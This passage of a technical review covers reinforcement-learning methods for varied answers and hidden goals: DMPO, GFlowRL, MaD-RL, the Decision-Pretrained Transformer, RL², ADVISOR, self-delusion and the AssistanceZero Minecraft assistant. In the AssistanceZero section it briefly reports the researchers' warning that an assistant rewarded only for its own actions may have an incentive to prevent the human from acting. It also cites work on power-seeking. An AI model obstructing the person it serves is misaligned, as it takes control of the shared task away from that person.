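These gains are weak evidence for the explanation based on divergence direction. The matching term alone scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's 38.4%. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's during training, whereas more varied token choices would have raised it. GRPO's answers shrank to fewer than 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed near 400, so DMPO may have improved partly because its reasoning did not become too short.

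The loss is not forward KL either, and forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when p and q are close. Li and colleagues also claim that a policy with zero matching loss gives answers in proportion to exp(r/α), but they overlook that the loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Suppose two 1,000-token answers have rewards of 1 and 0, and α = 1. At zero matching loss, their average log-probabilities per token differ by 1, so their total log-probabilities differ by 1,000, and the policy almost never gives the worse answer. DMPO also cannot restore an approach missing from the sampled group.

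Whether an algorithm is described as minimising forward or reverse KL can depend on the choice of target. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe pretraining, distillation and reinforcement learning in one framework. For right-or-wrong rewards, their target is the current policy restricted to correct answers. The forward KL from this target to the policy is −log ρ, where ρ is the policy's probability of answering correctly. For any one prompt, lowering −log ρ moves the policy in the same direction as raising ρ. Ordinary reward maximisation can therefore be described as minimising forward KL to a target that changes with the policy, whereas Li and colleagues describe it as minimising reverse KL to a fixed target.

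### Collapse through noise

Another explanation, from Huang and colleagues, is that collapse among correct answers comes from sampling noise. They prove that an ideal update, which raises reward while staying close to the current policy, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the mix among correct answers stays the same. Actual training uses a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise accumulates.

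Suppose two correct answers each have a probability of 50%, and an update shifts 10 percentage points of probability to whichever one the trainer samples. The probabilities become 60/40 or 40/60. On average they have not changed, but the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 in either case. After many such updates, one answer tends to dominate. Shifting probability away from the sampled answer has the same effect, and Huang and colleagues report that expected entropy also falls when every answer gets a reward of −1.

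Plain gradient ascent adds its own bias towards correct answers that are already more common. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and wrong answers have the remaining 40%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The gradient for each answer's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.16 for the more common answer and 0.08 for the other.

A KL penalty works against both effects by pulling the mix back toward the reference policy. The reference term in trajectory balance does the same, which may partly explain why FlowRL's answers are more varied than those from training with little or no penalty. Huang and colleagues propose conditional KL regularisation, a more selective penalty that limits drift in the mix of correct answers but leaves the model freer to stop producing wrong ones.

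### GFlowRL and the normalising constant

If log Z is only a baseline, an accurate estimate should matter little when the answers come from a recent policy. GFlowRL's experiments support this. FlowRL trains a network to estimate log Z, and replacing its estimates with random numbers gave an average maths accuracy of 36.2%, compared with 35.6% with the network. The network also made training unstable. In one FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps.

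GFlowRL removes the network that estimates log Z and instead uses the average of r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π_old(y) over the group, which equals log Z when the policy has reached the target. This average works much like the group mean in GRPO. GFlowRL also clips unusually large mismatches, with different limits for positive and negative ones.

| Model | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
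| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.8% | did not converge | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.4% | did not converge | 83.4% |

The GRPO and FlowRL figures for the 7B model repeat those in *FlowRL*, which shares two authors with GFlowRL. Without clipping, GFlowRL scored 37.0% on that model, so most of its advantage over FlowRL depends on clipping rather than on the new estimate of log Z. On the largest model, GFlowRL trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100, which makes the one-point gain more notable.

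The constant matters more when the answers come from another source, such as an old policy or a different model, and the trainer does not correct for this with probability ratios. The average of ∇log π is then no longer zero, so an error in log Z changes the optimum. In the running example, if the trainer sets log Z too high by 1 and samples A, B and C equally often throughout training, the best-fitting policy gives A 80% of the time, B 3% and C 17%, instead of 57%, 8% and 35%. With the correct constant, π* remains the best fit for any source that produces every answer. The policy gradient does not have this property, so trajectory balance is better suited to reusing old answers.

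Wang and colleagues estimate the constant before training begins. Their method, DISA, draws answers from a larger model μ and uses importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another:

Z = E_μ[ (π_ref(y)/μ(y)) exp(r(y)/β) ]

A small network learns these estimates and then stays fixed. The policy still trains on its own answers, so by the baseline argument the benefit should be small. With Qwen2.5-7B, DISA scored 33.5% and FlowRL scored 33.2%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, they scored 65.5% and 64.8%.

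### Variety is not uncertainty about the reward

FlowRL, DMPO and GFlowRL normally start from one reward function, so their varied answers do not represent uncertainty about the reward. A distribution over reward functions affects the result only if the trainer builds the target from it. Using the mean reward function gives the same optimum as PPO with a KL penalty. Another option is to mix the optimal policies for the separate functions, as posterior sampling does:

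T(y) = Σ_i p_i π_ref(y) exp(R_i(y)/β) / Z_i

With r1 and r2, T is the target of 59%, 40% and 1% used above. Minimising (log π(y) − log T(y))² would train one policy toward it. The constants Z_i are essential here because each one is inside the sum and sets the weight of one reward function. Dropping them would give the optimistic policy from the POETS section.

### MaD-RL: matching chosen shares

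Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, train a model so that its answers fall into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, in specified proportions. They find that a model trained with GRPO concentrates its answers in a single category. Raising the sampling temperature or rewarding entropy spreads the answers out, but these methods act on tokens and push only toward a uniform distribution.

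Expected reward is linear in each category's share of the answers, so a fixed reward per answer cannot make a specific mixture the only optimum. The reward has to depend on how often each category currently occurs. Let t_k be the target share of category k and s_k its current share. To reduce the squared distance Σ_k (s_k − t_k)², the trainer can give each answer in category k a reward of 2(t_k − s_k). If the target is 60% A and 40% B but the model produces 90% A and 10% B, answers in A get a reward of −0.6 and answers in B get +0.6. Both rewards reach zero when the shares match the target. MaD-RL covers a wider family of divergences, and Kulkarni and colleagues show that earlier work amounts to the squared-distance case.

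The target shares could come from a distribution over reward functions, with each category containing the answers that suit one function. The trainer would have to supply the shares and classify answers reliably. Asking a model to randomise may not be enough. According to research reviewed in *Sample What You Say* (2026), instruction-tuned models tend to repeat one answer when asked for a random draw, even when they can describe the correct distribution.

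Matching shares is useful for generating synthetic data that should resemble a population. It works less well for an assistant, because drawing from a random mixture often gives users an answer that suits someone else.

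## Imitating experts who know the reward function

A trainer who draws a reward function for an episode knows it even if the policy does not, and can often work out the best answer under it. Imitation methods use this knowledge to train the policy to predict what an expert who knew the reward function would do.

1. The trainer draws a reward function R_i from the distribution.
2. The trainer finds the best action a* under R_i, by solving the problem exactly or by training a specialist policy for it.
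3. The trainer stores a* together with x, the information that the final policy will have when it acts.
4. One policy learns by supervised training to predict a* from x.

The usual loss is −log π(a*|x). Let p(a|x) be the probability that a is the best action, given x. The average loss equals the entropy of p plus KL(p ‖ π), so it is lowest when π equals p. The trained policy therefore chooses each action with the probability that it is best, which is posterior sampling.

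In the running example, the policy sees only the prompt, so it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its average reward is 0.52, compared with 0.6 for always answering A. It never answers C, even if C is worth 0.99 under both reward functions, because no expert chooses C. As with posterior sampling, doubling r2 or adding a constant to it has no effect. A trainer could make the policy always give its most probable answer, which is A here, but it would still answer A if C had the highest mean reward, at 0.65.

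### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) applies this recipe to policies that learn about a task from a record of earlier attempts. Its model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), uses the same type of network as a language model. Each training example contains a record of states, actions and rewards from one task, a query state, and the best action a* in that state as the label. The loss sums −log π(a*) over every partial record, from one interaction to the full length, so the model learns to act on little evidence as well as on a lot.

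After training, the weights stay fixed. In a new task, the record starts empty, and the model repeatedly samples an action and adds the result to the record. If someone supplies a record in advance, the model picks the most probable action instead of sampling one.

Suppose the records in the running example show the reward of each earlier answer. With an empty record, DPT gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the record shows that C earned 0.55, these probabilities stay the same, because C earns this under both reward functions. If it shows that A earned 0, DPT always gives B.

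Lee and colleagues prove that DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling, with the distribution of training tasks as the prior. The result requires that the model fit the training distribution perfectly and that the actions in the records be compliant, meaning they were chosen using only the record so far. Actions chosen by a random policy or PPO are compliant, but those chosen by an expert who knows the goal are not.

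For tasks with several steps, the proof requires an extra input to the model. Posterior sampling draws one task and keeps it for a whole episode, but a model that sampled afresh at each step might walk toward one possible goal and then turn toward another. To keep it heading for the same goal, the modified model also receives the states and actions so far in the episode, and treats those actions as if an expert had chosen them. The DPT in the experiments lacks this input, so it only approximates posterior sampling on such tasks.

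For tasks with finitely many states, the theorem implies that total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The bound also contains a factor for how much more common a task is in testing than in training, so it gives no guarantee for tasks that never appeared in training.

### What DPT learned in experiments

The simplest tests used bandits, which are stateless problems where the policy repeatedly chooses between actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. DPT was trained on five-armed bandits with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On 200 new bandits, it matched Thompson sampling and another standard exploration rule, although its training contained no instruction to explore. It explored because its predictions varied while the evidence was weak.

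DPT can also find structure that the algorithm producing its records did not use. In one test, the rewards were linear in hidden features of the arms, and the records came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT clearly beat that algorithm and performed almost as well as one that was given the features.

In Dark Room, an agent searches a 10 × 10 grid for an invisible goal and earns 1 for each step it spends there. Lee and colleagues kept 20 goals out of training. Given records of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1, DPT achieved an average return of 61.5. Performance hardly changed when they replaced the optimal actions used as training labels with those of PPO agents trained separately on each of the 80 training goals, so the labels did not have to be perfect.

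Good performance does not prove that the model is a posterior sampler. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests two properties that every posterior sampler must have on these problems. First, reordering a record, or changing it in other ways that leave the total evidence the same, should not change the action probabilities. Second, if the model continues a record with its own predicted actions and rewards, the action probabilities should stay the same on average. In the running example, the predicted reward for A might raise the probability of A to 100% or lower it to zero, but the average must still be 60%.

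DPT failed the test of equal evidence on Gaussian, yes-or-no and linear bandits, even where its performance closely matched that of Thompson sampling. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues ran the other test on two variants that do, and both failed. Designing the model to ignore order did not remove the violations. The tests detect systematic deviations but don't measure how much reward is lost, so they are stronger evidence against treating DPT's probabilities as beliefs than against using DPT as a policy.

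### RL²: learning to explore from reward

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy for the same kind of problem without an expert. It groups several episodes with the same hidden task into a trial. The policy is a recurrent network whose internal memory lasts for the whole trial and resets before the next. Its input includes its previous action and reward. A policy-gradient method maximises the total reward over the trial. Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, and Lee and colleagues later used PPO for their version.

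No term in the objective rewards exploration, but *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that what the policy discovers early raises its reward in later episodes. The best policy for this objective explores only as much as the remaining time justifies, whereas posterior sampling ignores how much time is left.

| Running example | Imitator | Best policy for total reward |
|---|---|---|
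| One answer, no evidence | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Two answers, reward visible after each, C worth 0.65 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| One answer, with the option to ask first for a penalty of 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

With two answers, the best policy starts with A, which is as informative as B and earns more reward. A policy trained by RL² can learn all three of these behaviours, but training may not succeed.

The bandit results of Duan and colleagues show the same difference. The Gittins index in the next table optimally balances exploration and reward for an endless bandit with discounted rewards, though the experiments had to approximate it. Each figure is the total reward, averaged over 1,000 bandits.

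| Bandit | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 choices | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 choices | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 choices | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² fell short of the Gittins index on the largest bandit problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. The network could learn to explore by imitation because the Gittins index had no more information about the arms than the network did.

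DPT can learn from stored records but needs a good action label for every training task, whereas RL² needs only rewards but has to run its own policy through many trials. RL²'s bandit training took up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000. Its results on a maze task varied greatly with the network's random starting weights. In Dark Room, DPT reached a higher final return than RL², although RL² had only four episodes to adapt, while the comparison with other methods ran for 40 episodes.

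### Larger models and weaker labels

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, trained a DPT with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. They tested it on 46 new tasks, with demonstrations of up to 2,500 steps in the record. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%, the model scored between 78% and 102% in four of the ten domains. These tests measure how well the model infers a task from an expert's behaviour, but not whether it can explore a new task by itself. When it started with an empty record on its training tasks, it improved from one episode to the next in most domains.

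Other recent work tries to relax the data requirements. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) replaces action labels with targets from Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of each action from recorded rewards and transitions. This helps when the recorded behaviour is poor and nobody knows the best actions. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), other methods keep the action labels but give more weight to actions that earned high rewards.

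*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) keeps DPT's labels but replaces the rewards in its records with comparisons between behaviours. This setup is closer to an assistant that learns from a user's choices, though training still requires knowing the best action for every task.

### Fitting one policy to several improved ones

A policy can learn by imitating experts that are not yet optimal for their reward functions. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) compute a slightly improved version of the current policy for each reward function, then train one policy to imitate all of them. They designed the method for known objectives that conflict, such as a robot's speed and its energy use.

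1. For each objective k, the trainer estimates Q_k(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy.
2. The trainer reweights the current policy toward actions with a high Q_k:

   q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp( Q_k(s, a)/η_k )

3. The trainer chooses the temperature η_k so that the average KL(q_k ‖ π_old) equals a set limit ε_k. A larger ε_k gives objective k more influence.
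4. Supervised training fits a new policy by minimising Σ_k KL(q_k ‖ π), with a further limit on how far the policy may move in one round.

Without the limit in step 4, the new policy is the plain average of the improved ones. In the running example, both temperatures are about 1 when the starting policy is uniform and ε = 0.076 for both reward functions.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved for r1 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
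| Improved for r2 | 18% | 50% | 32% |
| New policy, equal limits | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| New policy, limit for r2 lowered to 0.02 | 38% | 30% | 32% |

Doubling r2 would also double its temperature, so the numbers in the table would not change. C also keeps a substantial share because each target moves only a small distance from the current policy, whereas an expert who already knew the reward function would have dropped C at once.

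Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on a bandit with two objectives and three actions, one of which was a compromise. With equal limits for the two objectives, the policy settled on the compromise. It still did when they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, whereas a policy trained on a weighted sum of the rewards switched to the action that was best for the first objective.

The researchers trained many policies, with different limits or weights, for a simulated humanoid that should run fast and use little energy. They scored each method's set of policies by its hypervolume, which is larger when the set offers better trade-offs. The new method scored 7.1 million and the weighted sum 6.4 million. With an energy penalty ten times as large, the new method scored 69 million and the weighted sum 26 million. In a motion-copying task whose objectives mostly agreed, the weighted sum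 had the higher hypervolume.

When the limits ε_k are small, the temperature η_k is approximately σ_k/√(2ε_k), where σ_k is the standard deviation of Q_k under the current policy. The update then approximately improves the policy on the sum of the objectives' advantages, each multiplied by √ε_k/σ_k. This is close to Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting, except that the standard deviations change as the policy learns. To give r1 and r2 relative weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a trainer would set ε₁ to 2.25 times ε₂.

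The method shares variance voting's main weakness, which is that it ignores how much is at stake under each reward function. A reward function that hardly distinguishes between the answers gets a low temperature, so its small differences count as much as another function's large ones. That makes sense when the units are arbitrary, but not when one group of users really cares less.

### The imitation gap

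An expert who knows the reward function has no reason to look for information about it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, show how badly a policy that copies such an expert can perform. In their Poisoned Doors problem, the agent chooses one of several doors. Door 1 hides a reward of 1 but needs a code. The code never changes, so the agent can learn it by trial and error. One of the other doors hides a reward of 2 and the rest hide a penalty of 2, and their order changes each episode.

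The expert knows which door has the reward of 2 and always opens it. The agent doesn't know which door that is, so it learns to choose at random among all the doors except door 1. With four doors, it loses 0.67 on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code. No amount of extra data helps, because the expert never opens door 1.

Weihs and colleagues prove that if an imitator sees only part of the state and fits its data perfectly, its policy is the average of the expert's policies over all the states that look the same to it. They call the difference between this policy and the expert's the imitation gap. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher inimitable when there is such a gap.

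Averaging also makes the imitator worse at gathering information. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with the goal ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right, and can see only one step ahead. A sensible policy walks in one direction and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, so the imitator is trained to go left half the time and right half the time. Until it sees an end of the corridor, it steps left or right at random. It takes 81 steps on average to see an end, and 91 to reach the goal.

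The same averaging makes DPT a posterior sampler. DPT can recover from a wrong guess because it observes the reward and can try again. But it would not learn to ask the user a question or read a sign if an expert who knew the goal would never do so.

The problem also arises in language models trained by self-distillation, where one model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher's prompt also contains extra information such as a reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined partial solutions in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student had made a mistake. With the reference, the teacher still reached a correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. With an unrelated reference, the teacher's rate was only 32%, so the advantage came from the reference's content. The student can at best match the teacher's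 average over the possible references, and the paper's analysis predicts that this can make the student less certain. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), concludes that the harm depends on the kind of extra information and is greatest when that information presupposes the solution.

### Closing the gap

Weihs and colleagues' own remedy, ADVISOR, combines imitation with PPO and decides between them state by state. An auxiliary policy learns purely by imitation, which shows how well the student could copy the teacher from what it sees. The main policy then minimises

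w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × PPO loss, with w(s) = exp( −α KL(π_teacher ‖ π_aux) )

If the teacher always puts all its probability on one action, w is the auxiliary policy's probability of that action raised to the power α. In the running example with α = 4, the weight on imitation is 0.6⁴ = 0.13 when the teacher chooses A and 0.4⁴ = 0.03 when it chooses B. Both weights are small, so the student learns mostly from PPO, which favours A. If the user has already revealed the reward function, the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher's action, so w is close to 1 and the student imitates the teacher.

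The two navigation tasks in the next table take place in realistic simulated buildings. The agent has to reach given coordinates in one task and find an object of a given type in the other.

| Training method | Poisoned Doors, reward | Coordinates, success | Object, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | −0.59 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Imitation and PPO combined | −0.17 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
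| ADVISOR | 1 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

PPO alone ended slightly ahead of ADVISOR on the object task, though ADVISOR was ahead after a tenth of the training, at 22.7% against 11.1%. ADVISOR needs a reward as well as a teacher. Where it relies on PPO, it optimises the mean reward function, so the scales of the reward functions matter again.

A trainer can also change the teacher. *RAIL* (2026), unrelated to the risk-averse method of the same name in the TrashBot test, restricts the teacher to information that the student could recover from its own observations. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) hides private information, such as the location of the goal, from the teacher during training. Both papers report better students than strong comparison methods produced. In the running example, such a teacher would not know which reward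 function applied, so it would always give A, and the student could copy it exactly.

The drawback of a teacher that doesn't know the reward function is that it has to solve the same problem as the student. If the student should explore or ask questions, the teacher has to discover those strategies itself. The Gittins index provides such a teacher for bandits, and a planner that works from the student's beliefs can provide one for some larger problems.

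### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An imitator can also mistake its own choices for an expert's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model acts by itself, it picks a box at random because it doesn't know where the prize is. But once its choice is added to the record, the model treats it as an expert's choice and becomes certain that the box holds the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

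The effect can outweigh contrary evidence. In their bandit example, the best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model trained on this expert tries arm 3 and gets nothing. The failure is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best as it is otherwise. But an expert would be six times as likely to choose arm 3 if it were the best, and the model treats its own choice of arm 3 as evidence too. Together these double the odds that arm 3 is best, so the model's belief in it rises from 20% to 33% after a failure, when it should fall to 8%.

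In one simulated run, the model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and received only five rewards. Another run also settled on a wrong arm, and a third found the best one. All three runs of a corrected model found the best arm.

The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which in causal inference means values set from outside. They then carry no information about why an expert might have chosen them. The belief in each possible task, θ, becomes

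P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) Π_t P(o_t | θ, a_t)

where a_t is an action and o_t the observation that followed. The uncorrected model also multiplies by P(a_t | θ), the probability that an expert would have chosen that action.

DPT's compliance condition has the same purpose. If the actions in the training records don't depend on hidden knowledge of the task, the model learns to infer the task from the actions' results and not from the actions themselves. *Vintix II* does not meet this condition, because its records come from task-specific demonstrators with varying noise in their actions. A model trained on such records can learn to treat its own actions as evidence about the task, although the effect can be small when observations are informative.

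*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a related error in models of driving. In recordings of human drivers, the dashboard brake light is usually on just before further braking, because a hazard causes both. An imitator that cannot identify the hazard may learn to brake whenever the light is on, including when its own braking has turned the light on.

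### Training on the imitator's own behaviour

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure, counterfactual teaching, that removes self-delusion. The model acts, and its action goes into the record. The expert, who knows the task, then names the action they would have taken at that point, and the loss compares the model's prediction with this label. Because the model's actions during training come from its own guesses, it learns that they carry no hidden information.

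This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because if the model chooses a different action from the one in the recording, nobody knows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues left learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem, and argued that it requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

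A compromise is to learn from recordings first and interact later. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a model can learn from recordings most of what it needs, such as the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, and then lose its delusions through a comparatively short period of training on its own behaviour.

Counterfactual teaching does not close the imitation gap, because the expert who supplies the labels still knows the reward function. In the running example, the corrected model no longer infers what the user wants from its own first answer, but it still never asks the user.

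## AssistanceZero: PPO, imitation and planning compared when the goal is hidden

An imitator avoids the imitation gap if its teacher knows no more than it does, and a planning algorithm can be that teacher. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant this way and compared it with assistants trained by PPO and by imitating a human expert. Each assistant had to help someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the house plan.

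### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. Each episode begins by randomly drawing a starting state and a goal θ. At each step, both players choose an action and receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action and a_R is the assistant's. The human's policy π_H(a_H|s, θ) can depend on the goal, but the assistant's policy π_R(a_R|h) depends only on the history h of states and both players' actions so far. The objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over goals.

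The running example fits this definition if the user can reply to questions, with r1 or r2 as the goal.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because each depends on the other. Shah and coauthors showed in 2020 that the problem becomes simpler once the trainer fixes the human's policy. The human is then part of the environment, and the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the policy sees only part of the state. Here the full state is (s, θ) and the assistant sees s. Its belief about the goal follows from Bayes' rule:

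b(θ|h) ∝ p(θ) Π_t π_H(a_H,t | s_t, θ)

The product leaves out the assistant's own actions, as in the correction for self-delusion. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) studies a variant in which the human communicates the goal only later. Until then, the assistant maximises its expected performance over the plausible goals, which gives it a reason to avoid irreversible side effects.

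### A house that only one player can see

The Minecraft world in these experiments is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The goals are houses from an existing dataset, with separate sets for training and testing. There are over 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

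The reward is the reduction in edit distance, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid into the goal. A correct action by either player earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. If the assistant thinks a placement is correct with probability p, the expected immediate reward is 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. Some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, require little knowledge of the goal, while the final decorations require a lot.

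The players cannot talk, so the assistant has to learn about the house from what the human builds and corrects. In training, a simulated human takes the human's role. For the comparison with PPO, this simulated human was a network trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of people building houses.

### What PPO learned

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses.

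| Assistant | Goal completed by both players | Human's place and break actions | Goal built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| + reward for its own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| + auxiliary supervised loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

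When PPO worked alone with the goal visible, it completed 99% of the house within ten minutes, so the building itself was not the obstacle.

Laidlaw and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because PPO has to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions from a very noisy reward signal. A placement that the assistant is 60% sure about earns 0.2 on average, but each attempt earns +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The shared reward also includes the results of the human's actions, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements are wrong, so the data most clearly favour not building. Once the policy stops building, it gets little further evidence about when building would increase the reward.

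The experiments fit this account without proving it. Memory should help an assistant that infers the goal from a series of human actions, but PPO did slightly better without it, which suggests that it had not learned to use the history. AssistanceZero, by contrast, built 25.2% of the goal with memory in a smaller test and −0.6% without it. (A negative share means that the assistant undid more than it contributed.)

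Laidlaw and colleagues also gave PPO an extra loss for predicting the goal, which reduced the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8% when added to the best version. Learning to predict the goal was therefore not enough, at least when PPO still had to learn from rewards how to use the prediction. The small PPO figures are also unstable. In an appendix, what appears to be the same set-up as the 3.5% entry scored 0.0%.

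### A reward that changes the game

The auxiliary loss in the best PPO version compares the block the assistant places with the block that belongs there. It gives the policy a signal for choosing a useful position even if the block type is wrong, and it fades out during training.

The other change, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, reduces noise by removing the human's rewards from the signal. It also changes the objective, because the assistant now gains by placing a correct block before the human can, whereas the shared reward is the same whoever places it. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this "could be dangerous", because the assistant may have an incentive to prevent the human from acting. They do not report that their assistant did so. Without the change, though, their PPO assistants mostly moved around, did nothing, or placed and broke the same block repeatedly.

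### Planning with a predicted goal

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero needs the reward and next state for each move it tries. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the hidden goal and the next state depends on what the human does, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both.

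The network takes the history as input and outputs a policy, an estimate of the future return, a probability for each block type at each position in the goal, and a probability for each possible human action.

1. At the current history h, the search selects the assistant action a with the highest score

   Q(h, a) + c π(a|h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

   where Q is the average return found for that action so far, N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(h) is the number of tries for all actions together.
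2. The search draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over goals, weighted by their predicted probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not tried before. There, the network's estimate of the return stands in for the rest of the episode.
5. It updates Q for every action along the path.

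The second term in step 1 favours actions that have high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each move, then chooses an action with probability proportional to N(h, a)^1.5. If 80 simulations tried one action and 20 tried another, the probabilities are 89% and 11%.

Step 3 uses the mean reward function, but the beliefs behind that mean change during the simulated episode. Each simulated human action becomes part of the history, so the network revises its prediction of the goal. The search can therefore find that waiting for the human's next block before building gives a higher expected reward, whereas posterior sampling would give the assistant no reason to wait.

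The search has to score the human's action with the belief updated after that action, because the human knows the goal and the action is evidence about it. Suppose the assistant gives stone a 10% chance of being correct at some position, and the simulated human then places stone there. Under the old belief, this action would have an expected reward of −0.8, even though the human's choice is evidence that stone is correct. For its own actions, the assistant can use the belief from before the human moved, which reduces noise without changing the average.

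The goal prediction treats each position separately, so by itself it cannot represent that a wall is either all stone or all wood. This makes no difference to the immediate reward, because the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that position. The network can still account for such patterns by revising its predictions for the whole wall after the human places one block.

### The five terms of the loss

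After each round of play, training adjusts the network to reduce the average over time steps of

λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ|h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ|h) ‖ p_old(θ|h)) − λ₅ log p(a_H|h)

The term with λ₁ trains the policy to imitate the search. Since π_search does not depend on the parameters being trained, minimising this KL divergence is equivalent to supervised training with the search's probabilities as labels. The search uses only the history, so the policy can copy it without an imitation gap. Unlike recorded demonstrations, the labels also cover situations that the assistant itself has reached, and the trainer can generate as many as the available compute allows.

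The λ₂ term trains the value output V to predict G, the discounted return that followed. Its weight is 0.01, compared with 1 for the policy term.

The λ₃ term, which has a weight of 3, trains the goal prediction. The trainer drew θ at the start of the episode, so it can use θ as a label even though the network does not receive it as input. This signal is much more direct than PPO's because it gives the correct block at every position, including those where nobody has built.

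The term with λ₄ limits how far the goal prediction moves from p_old, the network's prediction when it collected the data. Laidlaw and colleagues added this term because the goal prediction overfitted to recent houses. The term's weight rises from 0 to 30 during training. Without the term, the assistant built 18.1% of the goal instead of 25.2%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The λ₅ term, which has a weight of 1, trains the network to predict the human's next action. The search needs these predictions for step 2.

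After training, the assistant performs about as well without search. It built 27.3% of the goal using the policy output alone, compared with 27.0% with search, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at test time.

Some of AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO may come from extra computation during training. The reported settings imply that AssistanceZero collected about 8.2 million steps of experience and PPO about 4.9 million, and AssistanceZero ran a search at every step. It also reused old data from a replay buffer. The comparison shows that the whole method works far better than a carefully tuned PPO on this task, but not how much of the gain comes from separating prediction and action.

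### Imitating a human assistant

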